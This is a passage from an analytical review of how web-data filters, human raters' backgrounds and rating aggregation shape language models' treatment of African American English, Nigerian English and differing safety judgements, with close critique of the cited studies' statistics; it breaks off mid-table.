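The estimate for RedPajama-v2 is rough. Its margin of error is ±0.09 percentage points, and the raw counts Deas and colleagues list for the sample would give 0.39%. Many of the corpora also differ in their sources, so filtering is not the only reason for the differences. Comparing FineWeb with FineWeb-Edu better isolates the effect of filtering, because FineWeb-Edu is FineWeb with an educational filter applied. The AAE share fell about thirtyfold, which implies that a page labelled AAE was about a thirtieth as likely to pass the filter as the average page.

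But most pages with the AAE label may not be AAE. Three native speakers with training in linguistics read 1,054 texts from C4, most of them labelled AAE. The share of labelled texts in which they found features of AAE fell as the classifier's confidence rose, from 45% at probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6 to 23% above 0.9. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. The classifier had learned which words were common in tweets from Black neighbourhoods, and pages full of rappers' names contain many of those words.

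Weighting each band of confidence by its size gives a confirmation rate of about 42%. That rate covers only the C4 documents with a probability above 0.5, about 60,000 of the 280,000 that the classifier labelled as AAE. The classifier may also have missed AAE in longer documents that are unlike tweets, so the true share could be higher or lower than the table suggests.

The mislabelled pages also make the evidence about filters less reliable. If an educational filter deletes a list of rappers' names that was mislabelled as AAE, it has removed spam, but the deletion is counted as a loss of AAE. The thirtyfold fall therefore can't be used as an estimate of how much AAE the filter removed. The 42% removed by C4's blocklist is doubtful for the same reason, though it has some independent support. A separate tool for detecting grammatical features detected all 17 of the features it looked for less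 often after the blocklist was applied, including the missing "is" in sentences such as "he running".

### Lyrics and corporate imitation

The texts that did contain AAE were often a poor sample of how people speak. Deas and colleagues searched them for eight-token sequences that also appeared in a large collection of hip hop lyrics. They found matches in about 12% of the documents labelled AAE in C4 and nearly 15% in the version without the blocklist. Matches this short can be coincidental, but the method also misses lyrics that are spelled differently.

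The native speakers judged 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAE features unlikely to come from a native speaker. Most of those looked machine-made to them. Others came from companies' social media accounts, with lines such as "Ball out by clicking the link below". If 42% of the texts labelled as AAE contain it and about half of those are natural, only about one in five labelled texts is natural AAE.

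A model could learn AAE grammar from song lyrics and advertisements and associate it with bragging and sales talk, so more text in a variety may not mean that its speakers are describing themselves in their own words. The AAE speakers also judged that 25% of the C4 texts with AAE features reinforced stereotypes, but they agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so the figure is weak evidence.

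### A test of sixteen filters

Deas and colleagues then compared how 16 automated filters scored texts labelled AAE and texts labelled White-aligned in RedPajama-v2. The filters included language detectors, a toxicity filter and many quality classifiers. Thirteen gave lower average scores to the AAE texts.

This result is weaker than it looks. To be safe, the researchers used only texts with a probability of at least 0.8, the range where native speakers had confirmed the fewest labels in C4. The White-aligned texts were also about 50% longer on average, and length alone can raise a score. Finally, a difference in average scores does not establish a difference in pass rates, which depend on where developers set the cut-off.

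Two of the three exceptions were classifiers that used Wikipedia as a reference. This is surprising because, according to the review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a Wikipedia standard would preserve mainly Standard American English in a neutral third person. A likely explanation is the texts' subject matter. Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, and Lucy and colleagues found that a Wikipedia classifier scored pages about music highly, so a page about rappers could pass regardless of its grammar.

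In a second test, Deas and colleagues used AAE from recorded conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven of the filters gave the conversations the highest scores. This suggests that filters would not necessarily reject everyday AAE, but the web contains few transcripts of everyday talk. The test had no matching conversations in Standard English, so it could not show whether dialect itself lowered the scores. To test that, an auditor would need the same pages in both varieties, with the same content and length.

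### Rewriting pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) ran an experiment of this kind in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, but varied style instead of dialect. They instructed a language model to rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's educational classifier and two similar ones.

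The FineWeb-Edu classifier's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, with increases in all 26 subject areas. At the usual cut-off of 3, between 5% and 7% of the rewritten pages passed where the originals had failed. That is a sizeable share, given that FineWeb-Edu keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb's tokens.

Some of the gain may be justified, because a clear layout helps a learner, and a model that rewrites a messy page may add or drop information despite its instructions. Still, the classifier evidently responds to style as well as content. Some of its response to style may come from the ratings it learned from. When people rated 100 pages by the same written criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points below those of a Llama model. These were pages on which rewriting had changed the classifier's score the most, so the gap on ordinary pages could be smaller.

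Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz did not test dialects. But if moving a page towards encyclopedic prose raises its score, a page in AAE or colloquial Singapore English would probably score lower than an equally informative page in encyclopedic prose. Anyone could test this in an afternoon with the public classifier.

### What better benchmark results show

The case for filtering is strong. Raw web text contains gibberish, advertisements and repetition, and Penedo and colleagues found that each step of their filtering improved results. The educational filter then raised a small model's accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) also found a benefit in German, where models learned more from several passes through a small, strictly filtered corpus than from one pass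 through a larger, more loosely filtered one.

But developers choose filters by their benchmark results, and Deas and colleagues point out that these benchmarks are unlikely to contain AAE. A filter could delete every AAE page in the crawl without lowering those results. Even within standard English, the ranking of filters depends on the benchmark. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu gave better results on MMLU and ARC, while DCLM's more conversational text did better on two tests of common sense. Nait Saada and colleagues got their best results on ARC's easier questions by using those questions as the reference set, so in that case "quality" meant similarity to the test.

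Penedo and colleagues also measured how well their models predicted text from different sources, which most benchmarks leave out. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was generally better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, while the one trained on FineWeb was generally better at predicting AAE tweets. The FineWeb model was also better at predicting text from 4chan and Gab, two forums known for abuse, so a looser filter lets in more text that developers have good reason to exclude.

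The benchmark gains are still useful, since an AAE speaker revising for a chemistry exam benefits from a model that answers more chemistry questions correctly. But they don't show whether the model can answer those questions when they are worded as that speaker would normally word them. A developer can find out only by including such wording in the tests used to choose between filters.

The technical case for strict filtering may also weaken as computing power grows. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (2023), a survey, cites an experiment in which aggressive filtering made models worse at many tasks. Mohri and colleagues trained models of different sizes on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The raw text gave the worst results with little computing power, but the best with models of at least 330 million parameters and enough passes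 through the data. It did best even though the researchers measured success by how well the models predicted filtered and synthetic text. They estimate that raw text could also give the best results for a full crawl of 240 trillion tokens at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, but this extrapolates very far from small models.

Training on unfiltered text would restore AAE only to its share of the crawl. Much of that AAE would still be song lyrics, keyword lists and advertising copy, judging by what the native speakers found in C4. To give a model a fair sample of how AAE speakers talk and write, developers would have to find data outside the crawl and work with the speakers.

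## Checking what raters reward as fluent and intelligent

Raters can strengthen or weaken the tendencies a model learned in pretraining. To find out whether they pass on a preference for a particular kind of English, an auditor has to establish who they are and test which wording they choose when the content is the same. Only a few researchers have run such tests.

### Who the raters are

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of 21 raters on an OpenAI summarisation project. They came from a range of countries but were more likely to be White and American. The raters for InstructGPT had a different profile two years later. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, and 19 of them answered a survey published in *Training language models to follow instructions with human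 feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% and Americans 17%. The others came from seven countries, including India and Zimbabwe, and nobody gave their nationality as Nigerian or Kenyan. About three quarters were under 35, and nine in ten had a degree.

Anthropic's raters in 2022 all lived in the United States. Chalkidis records that 68% were White and more than 70% had a degree. The documents for Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 give neither the number of raters nor their backgrounds. Documents for newer models from all the companies contain even less about raters.

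Journalists have supplied some of the missing information. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers* draws on a year of interviews with people in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya who train language models. But "training AI" covers many jobs. In 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, a Kenyan worker describes labelling pornography frame by frame for eight hours a day, then writing messages in the persona of a sex chatbot. Labelling images gives a language model no information about prose style, and a report that Kenyans worked on AI doesn't establish that they chose between two versions of an answer.

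Some recruiters look for specialists in written English. The journalists Marché Arends and Kathryn Cleary examined more than 5,770 postings by Mindrift, a platform for freelance AI work, and found titles such as "Freelance English Editor – AI Tutor" and "Freelance English Proofreader". Applicants normally had to submit a CV and state their language proficiency. It is unclear from the job titles how many of these people compare answers. If many do, the data will contain the judgements of people whose job is to remove non-standard forms, and shifting from general raters to experts could strengthen the preference for the standard variety.

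### What raters have to judge

*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) lists a good education and excellent English among the usual requirements for raters. For Llama 2, Meta tested candidates on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, although Chalkidis notes that these tests may have applied only to people who wrote example answers. Most grammar tests would presumably mark "who keep dragging me" as wrong.

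OpenAI screened candidate raters partly by how often they ranked answers in the same order as its researchers, with a flexible cut-off at 75% agreement. This favours people who share the researchers' taste, so it should weaken any regional taste in the data. The chosen raters agreed with one another 73% of the time. A second group from the same suppliers, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed with one another 77% of the time and had similar preferences overall. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of the excluded group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The preferences therefore carry over to other raters from the same suppliers, but this experiment could not test whether users in other countries share them.

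OpenAI's instructions for its final evaluations define a helpful answer partly by "writing in clear language". They also ask raters to think internationally, for example by not assuming that "football" means the American game. None of their examples of helpful behaviour concerns dialect or formality. In borderline cases, the instructions tell raters to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. People expect customer assistants to be polite and careful, so a rater could follow this rule and always pick the more formal answer. Anthropic mostly let its raters interpret "helpful" and "honest" as they saw fit.

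### Why formal English can signal education

Most Americans pick up casual English at home and learn formal English at school. Chooi (2026) writes in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models* that most people in Nigeria learn English only at school, through textbooks and examinations. Formal English, unlike casual English, is therefore good evidence of schooling there, and Nigerians use "colloquial English" to mean bad English. A Nigerian reader may take "it is" rather than "it's" as a sign of knowledge and care, where an American would find it a little stiff.

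A rater with this background has correctly learned that formality is a sign of knowledge in people's writing. But a language model can produce formal sentences whether or not it knows the answer. If the rater still treats formality as a sign of knowledge when rating its answers, the reward model will learn to score formal answers higher.

A preference for formal answers would not be enough to identify where the raters came from. Chooi cites a survey in which 87% of students at a Nigerian college used contractions in their writing, and young, educated people are the most likely to do rating work. American raters may also mistake formal wording for quality, especially when they are in a hurry.

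### The "delve" hypothesis

In April 2024, the investor Paul Graham suggested that the word "delve" was a sign of bad writing, and many Nigerians objected on Twitter that it is ordinary in their formal English. The *Guardian* journalist Alex Hern then connected Nigerian English with ChatGPT's style. The software developer Simon Willison summarised the idea in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English* (2024) and called it "a pretty solid theory". He wrote that AI companies often send rating work to countries such as Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. If those raters favoured answers that sounded like good Nigerian English, ChatGPT would have learned to write that way.

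The theory that models favor "delve" because Nigerian raters preferred it can at least be tested. It requires that Nigerians use the word more than other English speakers do, that Nigerians rated answers for the models in question, and that they tended to choose the answers containing it. A rise in "delve" after post-training would be consistent with the theory but wouldn't establish any of these points.

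### A first test, with raters in India

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) began with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They identified 21 words that had become much more common between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 used more than human authors did. "Delves" rose from 0.2 to 14.4 uses per million words. In abstracts that ChatGPT wrote, the rate was 183 per million.

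These rates were far higher than any the researchers found in Wikipedia, news text or scientific preprints, so the model was probably not copying the frequencies in its pretraining corpus. They also searched the International Corpus of English, which has samples of many national varieties, and found no sign that the 21 words were especially common in any of them. This is only weak evidence against Hern's theory, because most of the samples contain about a million words. A word with a rate of three per million would appear about three times in such a sample, too few to reliably detect a doubling.

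To test the effect of post-training, Juzek and Ward gave two versions of Llama 2 the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites, and measured how uncertain each version was about the next word. The base model was about equally uncertain about both sets (1.62 for human text and 1.63 for ChatGPT's), while the chat version was less uncertain about ChatGPT's text (0.89) than about human text (1.05). Post-training had evidently made ChatGPT's style more predictable to the model, but the cause could have been the example answers as easily as the ratings. The style also differs from human writing in more than the 21 words.

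The researchers then recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts about the same paper, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. Across 607 ratings, participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, about 58% chose the other version. In the remaining pairs, about 52% chose the version with the words, which was also not significant. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had already learned to associate "delve" with ChatGPT. They also acknowledge that forcing ChatGPT to include particular words was a flaw, because a word such as "surpasses" reads badly in an abstract where it doesn't fit.

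The favoured words also change between models. In abstracts by the later GPT-4o-mini, "delves" fell from 183 to 23 uses per million, while "underscores" rose from 60 to 1,049. Juzek and Ward can't tell whether OpenAI intervened, raters grew tired of "delve" or the method played a part. An auditor who searched a newer model's output only for "delve" could miss the much larger rise in "underscores".

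*Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), which examines why models so often correct themselves for emphasis, applies Juzek and Ward's study beyond what it tested. The paper cites their finding about words to support its claim that human feedback is probably the main cause of this sentence pattern, but acknowledges that this is an inference.

### A second test, with raters mostly in Africa

In their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) used the models' own output to choose which words to test. They gave the first halves of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020 to the base and post-trained Instruct versions of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, had both write continuations, and compared how often each model used each word.

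| Word | Base model, uses per million | Instruct model, uses per million |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| necessitate | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

The exact ratios are unreliable because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the base model's 2.3 million words. "Radar" is an accident of the sample, since several abstracts were about radar and only the Instruct model kept writing about it. But the overall pattern is clear, because of the 814 words that the Instruct model used significantly more than the base model, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts.

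To create the rating task, the researchers had the Instruct model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They discarded any version with one of the 21 well-known words, including "delve", and scored the rest by how many of the newly identified words they contained, giving more weight to words with larger increases. They kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps in score, matched for length. Using the widest gaps makes a small preference easier to detect, but the result applies to whole abstracts with unusually many or few of these words, not to any single word.

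Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people in Global South countries where English is an official language or widely used. Ninety percent were in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Almost half failed the checks, mostly by missing an instruction hidden in the text to click the left button, and excluding them left 4,039 ratings. The remaining participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

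The main statistical test gave a probability of less than one in a hundred that so large a difference would arise by chance. That test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, although each participant rated up to 20 pairs and the same 30 pairs were used repeatedly. The researchers also ran a regression that allows for this and reported an overwhelming result, but it appears to compare the 52.4% with zero rather than with 50%, which would indicate no preference. The reported figures imply a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the true preference could lie anywhere from 49.3% to 55.5%. Because that range includes 50%, the evidence that these participants had any preference is suggestive at best.

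Participants chose the version with more favoured words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards and suggest that "nuanced", like "delve", may have begun to sound machine-written. If so, participants in 2025 are an imperfect stand-in for the raters who trained the models.

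The study had no comparison group. It compared African and Southeast Asian participants' choices with chance, and never showed the same pairs to people in Britain or the United States. Americans might have chosen the same abstracts 52.4% of the time, or more often. The Indian participants in the earlier study can't serve as a comparison because they rated different texts. The result therefore can't show that the taste is regional, and Juzek and Ward don't claim that it does. They suggest that age could explain it, since raters tend to be young and nearly all the overused words were already spreading before ChatGPT. The task could also explain it, because people who skim unfamiliar text may rely on impressive words to judge its quality quickly.

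### What a 52.4% preference could do in training

Suppose the 52.4% is correct and a reward model learns it exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap in reward is the logarithm of 52.4/47.6, or about 0.096. At the optimum for RLHF, training multiplies the odds of the favoured version by exp(0.096/β), where a smaller β lets the model move further from its starting point. The table shows the effect when the favoured version starts with a 50% chance and when it starts with a 1% chance.

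| β | Odds multiplied by | Starting at 50% | Starting at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 0.05 | 6.8 | 87% | 6.5% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 99% | 55% |

Ouyang and colleagues used a β of 0.02 for InstructGPT, so the last row is not an extreme case. In principle, a preference too slight for any rater to notice could produce increases as large as those in Llama's vocabulary.

Like the earlier calculation with a 55% preference, this is only an illustration, because real training does not reach the optimum. InstructGPT's training also mixed in ordinary web text, which would pull the model back towards normal word frequencies. The result is also very sensitive to the starting preference. At a β of 0.1, the low end of the range, 49.3%, cuts the odds by about a quarter, while the high end, 55.5%, multiplies them by about nine. For the pairs with "nuanced", the same calculation predicts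 that training would cut the odds to about a quarter of their starting value, but the Instruct model used the word far more than the base model. Either the raters who trained Llama had different tastes from the participants, or something other than ratings made "nuanced" common.

### Llama before and after a platform left Nigeria

Chooi used a natural experiment to look for traces of Nigerian raters in the models themselves. In March 2024, workers in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan lost access to Remotasks, Scale AI's data-labelling platform. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in July 2024. If Meta bought ratings through Scale AI, Nigerians could have helped train Llama 2 but probably contributed much less to Llama 3.1.

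Chooi had the base and post-trained versions of both models answer the same two sets of test prompts, and counted every pair of neighbouring words in the answers. The next step was to compare these counts with 400,000 words of written Nigerian English and several million words of American English. The measure was the Jensen-Shannon distance. For two sets of word-pair frequencies P and Q, it uses their average, M, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) that also appears in the RLHF penalty:

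distance = √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M))

The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the texts share no word pairs. A model's lean is its distance from the American corpus minus its distance from the Nigerian one, so a larger lean means the model is relatively closer to Nigerian English.

| Model | Distance from Nigerian corpus | Distance from US corpus | Lean towards Nigerian |
|---|---|---|---|
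| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, post-trained | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, post-trained | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The two base models have the same lean. Post-training raised it by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. The gap between these changes, 0.0049, is the difference-in-differences, which removes anything that affected both models equally. Chooi concludes that Llama 2 moved towards Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 moved away from it.

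The distances support a weaker description, that post-training moved Llama 2 further from both corpora, though less far from the Nigerian one. Chooi reports no margin of error for these small changes and tests only one pair of models per family, at 13 billion parameters for Llama 2 and 8 billion for Llama 3.1.

Chooi also looked for the word pairs that contributed most to the difference. "It is" and "is not" were typical of both the Nigerian corpus and the post-trained Llama 2, while "it's a" and "it's not" were typical of the American corpus and the post-trained Llama 3.1. This fits the account of formal English as a sign of education. Llama 3.1 moved towards contractions, which also answers the objection that post-training makes every model more formal.

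But the corpora may differ in genre as well as nationality, as Chooi acknowledges. The American list includes "I was", "and then" and "trying to", which are common in stories and personal writing, while the Nigerian list includes "such as", "should be" and "of the", which are common in reports and essays. Both base models were closer to the Nigerian corpus, even though they had learned mostly from a web that Chooi describes as predominantly American. This is probably because the Nigerian texts resemble a model's answers in genre, rather than because the base models had picked up Nigerian English. If so, the changes after post-training could mean that Llama 2's answers became more like essays and Llama 3.1's more like conversation.

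Much else changed between the two models. According to Chalkidis, Meta reported 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2, whereas models generated most of the post-training data for Llama 3. Meta also said it removed from the newer data answers that were overly apologetic or had many emojis, so its staff were adjusting the tone directly. The involvement of Nigerian raters is an inference, since Chooi considers it highly likely that Meta used Scale AI but has no record of Nigerians rating answers for Llama 2. Meta could also have kept using older ratings after a platform closed.

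The counts for "delve" don't support the original theory. Chooi found 5 word pairs containing it among about 400,000 in the Nigerian corpus and 22 among 7 million in the American one, so the Nigerian rate was about four times as high. But one use of a word normally creates two pairs, so the Nigerian figure may reflect only two or three uses. Post-training raised the count from 1 to 7 in Llama 2 and from 2 to 12 in Llama 3.1. The relative increase was larger in Llama 2, but Llama 3.1 used the word more often, even though it supposedly had few or no Nigerian raters. Chooi therefore draws no conclusion about "delve".

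Chooi proposes a better version of this experiment, which would repeat the comparison with Kenyan and Philippine English. Similar corpora exist for both, and Remotasks shut out Kenyans but not Filipinos. If raters caused the change, the later model should lean less towards Kenyan English than the earlier one did, but no less towards Philippine English. If models do write like their raters, software that detects machine-written text could wrongly flag writing by Nigerians or Kenyans more often, even if they never use Llama, because their own formal English would resemble the models' output.

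### Training on preferences from four countries

Two Stanford researchers ran a small, more direct test of raters' influence. They took choices made by people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico from PRISM, a public dataset of preferences. They used about 600 pairs of answers per country, all from conversations in which participants had not been instructed to discuss values or controversial topics. They then used DPO (β = 0.1) to train four copies of a half-billion-parameter model, one on each country's choices.

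The American and British copies wrote slightly differently, with reliable differences in 3 of 22 features of style. The American copy used more colons and a slightly more varied vocabulary, and the British copy used more question marks. About one of the 22 comparisons would look reliable by chance at the usual threshold. A classifier using these features correctly identified which copy had written a text 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing.

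The researchers also used more than 2,500 questions from international surveys to test whether each copy had absorbed its raters' opinions. All four copies were closer to American and British opinion than to Chilean or Mexican. None was reliably closer to its own raters' country than to the others, and the Chilean and Mexican copies matched their raters' countries slightly worse than they matched the rest.

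This is a null result from a weak test. Six hundred pairs, seen three times in batches of 16, allow only about 110 updates to the model, so training probably stopped far short of the optimum in the formula. There was also only one copy per country, so the extra colons could come from chance in training instead of from American raters. Still, the experiment is a useful check on the calculation above, because it shows that training doesn't necessarily produce the large changes that a β of 0.1 permits.

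### How to test for a regional taste

The missing comparison would have raters in Nigeria, the Philippines and the United States judge the same pairs of answers, identical in content and length but different in formality. The groups should match in age and education, because otherwise a generational difference in taste could be mistaken for a national one. Giving half of each group a strict time limit would show how much of the preference comes from skimming. Because everyone would judge the same pairs, differences between pairs that affect all raters in the same way would cancel out when the groups are compared.

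The main obstacle is collecting enough ratings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.4 percentage points between two groups, a researcher would need about 6,800 ratings from each, even if every rating were independent. Juzek and Ward kept 4,039 in total. Pairs that differ more in formality would require fewer ratings, but they would make it easier for participants to guess the purpose of the study.

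A cheaper first step would be to use existing data. Anthropic has published about 160,000 comparisons by its American raters. Researchers could match the chosen and rejected answers for length, then count the contractions and formal words in each group. If Americans also favoured the formal versions, the explanation based on Nigerian schooling would be much weaker.

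## Checking whose judgement of safety and values counts

Raters pass on to the model their views of what is offensive, unsafe or biased, as well as their taste in wording. These views can differ even when every rater follows the instructions, because raters hold different values or have been insulted in different ways. Training usually needs one label per answer, so developers need a rule for combining the raters' judgements.

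### How ten votes become one label

Suppose ten raters judge whether a joke in a model's answer is offensive. Seven belong to group A and three to group B. One rater from group A and all three from group B say it is offensive.

| Rule | What the dataset records |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not offensive |
| Average | 40% offensive |
| Keep every rating | Four "offensive", six "not offensive" |
| Use one rater at random | "Offensive" with a 40% chance |
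| Keep only unanimous items | Nothing, because the item is dropped |

Under majority voting, the 40% of votes for "offensive" don't affect the label, so it doesn't reflect group B's unanimous view. If the developers had hired five people from each group with the same tendencies, they could expect about 5.7 of the ten votes to be for "offensive", enough to reverse the label.

Hiring more raters from the same population makes the minority view less likely to win a majority vote. If each rater has a 40% chance of saying "offensive", the majority says so 35% of the time on a panel of three and only about 2% of the time on a panel of 101.

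Keeping every rating preserves disagreement in the data, but RLHF can still amplify the majority's preference until the minority's preference almost disappears from the model's answers.

Raters often disagree. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) examined four content-moderation datasets. In each dataset, raters were unanimous on between 0.5% and 36% of items, and on average 26% to 47% of an item's raters disagreed with the majority. These figures exaggerate the conflict, because ratings of 3 and 4 on a five-point scale count as disagreement. The dataset with the least unanimity also had about 32 raters per item, which makes unanimity very unlikely.

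Preference data show the same pattern. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, cite an analysis of two such datasets which found that raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples, and that pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. They recommend publishing each rater's choice, and point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but also record the dissenting opinions.

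### Raters' beliefs and African American English

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, tested whether raters' beliefs affect what they label as toxic. In their first study, 641 Americans rated 15 social media posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts contained anti-Black statements, five were in AAE and five contained swearing. The raters also answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard scale of racist beliefs.

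People who scored high on that scale were much less likely to rate the anti-Black posts as racist (a correlation of −0.57). They were slightly more likely to rate the AAE posts as racist (a correlation of 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation). No belief or trait was reliably associated with rating AAE as offensive.

In the second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters gave AAE posts higher scores for both offensiveness and racism. But these posts could contain swearing and slurs, and the political gap was especially wide for posts with a reclaimed slur. The raters may therefore have reacted to particular words more than to the dialect.

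Black and White participants in the first study did not differ reliably in how offensive they found AAE. Only about 83 participants were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. Still, a developer who recruits raters by race alone can't assume that those raters will label AAE more fairly. Sap and colleagues suggest including AAE speakers or people who understand that the dialect's features are not toxic, and recording raters' attitudes with a few short questions.

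They also checked Perspective API, a widely used commercial toxicity detector. Its scores for AAE posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who believe in one correct English than with other people's ratings, by 0.14. This pilot result is consistent with raters' beliefs entering the detector through its training labels, but it can't establish that they did.

### The same conversations for every rater

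To compare groups fairly, researchers need many people to rate the same material. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues recruited 123 Americans to judge 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They aimed for equal numbers in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic categories. After removing 19 careless raters, they had 104 judgements of every conversation, whereas most such projects collect three to five.

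Each rater answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" counted as a judgement of "unsafe". Even under this strict rule, just over 60% of the judgements were "safe".

The company's safety experts also labelled the conversations, and they disagreed with the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of cases the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% the reverse happened. Using the crowd's majority label instead of the experts' would therefore have produced a much more permissive dataset. These percentages do not apply to ordinary conversations, because the sample was adversarial and the researchers had balanced it between safe and unsafe labels.

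Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, which corrects for agreement by chance, but White raters had the highest raw agreement, meaning they most often gave the same answer as one another. An auditor should look at both measures, because a group that calls nearly everything safe can have high raw agreement without agreeing about which conversations are dangerous.

### PRISM and the choice of a winning model

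By contrast, participants chose what to talk about in PRISM, whose data the Stanford researchers used to train country-specific models. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries and living in 38, through the research platform Prolific. The British and American samples roughly matched the census for age, ethnicity and gender. Recruiting separately in 33 other countries kept the largest pools of online workers from dominating the sample.

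Participants first filled in a survey about themselves and what they wanted from a model. Most agreed that factual, fluent and helpful answers mattered, with average scores of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should reflect their own values, with an average score of 54 and a wide spread.

Each participant was then asked to hold six conversations. Two could be about anything, two were about the participant's values, and two were about something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The best-rated model continued the conversation. This produced 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023.

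The first case study examined whether different people raise different topics. Some did, even after the researchers controlled for conversation type. Women and non-binary people discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than people in any other region did. But most small clusters of similar questions came from mixed groups. For example, the cluster around "Does God exist?" included seven religious and seven non-religious people.

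For the second case study, the researchers ranked the models with a method that resembles a random walk. A simulated walker moves from model to model, more often towards those that win direct comparisons, and a model's score is the share of time the walker spends there. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places when the ranking used only Americans' judgements. A small Llama 2 model fell seven places among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa.

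Part of this movement is probably noise. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 people at random, the top ten models were hard to separate. People also rated answers to their own questions, so a regional difference can come from the topic as well as the rater. Refusals and formatting also affected scores, but all the answer features the researchers tested together explained only 6% of the variation.

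The third case study is the most direct test of whose judgement counts. The researchers chose the model that a small group rated highest on average, then measured how well it suited everyone else. They did this with random samples of 10 to 100 people and with samples of 100 men, 100 White people or 100 people aged 45 and over.

Smaller samples more often picked a worse model. In the American data, letting only men choose gave worse results for the whole population than a representative sample did. Letting only White people choose gave the population slightly better results on average, but worse results for everyone who was not White. A developer who checked only the overall average would have preferred the all-White sample.

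The most popular model in the American sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when shown with three others, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Better sampling can make the choice of model fairer, but most people would still have preferred a different one.

### Training models on different groups' ratings

PRISM's case studies compare finished models. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), Ali, Zhao and colleagues instead trained models on the ratings of different groups. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts from a model without safety training. About three people rated each answer for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities.

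Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. For emotional awareness, Black participants' ratings were 44% higher than White participants', and conservatives' were about 27% higher than liberals'. These percentages probably describe odds rather than points on the scale, because the researchers used a regression that estimates the odds of giving a higher rating.

They then used DPO to train separate copies of seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the results:

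- Training on women's ratings gave toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's.
- Training on liberals' ratings gave emotional-awareness scores 0.049 higher than training on conservatives'.
- Training on White participants' ratings gave emotional-awareness scores 0.046 higher than training on Black participants'.

These differences are statistically reliable, but the last two are easy to misread. Black and conservative participants had found more of the original answers emotionally aware, yet GPT-4o-mini gave lower scores to the models trained on their ratings. A different scorer might have reversed the result. The researchers report that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but this doesn't establish that its scores match Black or conservative raters' idea of emotional awareness. A fair test would have each group rate the model trained on its own preferences.

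The technical choices had larger effects on toxicity than the raters' gender did:

| How the researchers prepared the ratings | Change in toxicity score after training |
|---|---|
| Every rating, five-point scale | −0.242 |
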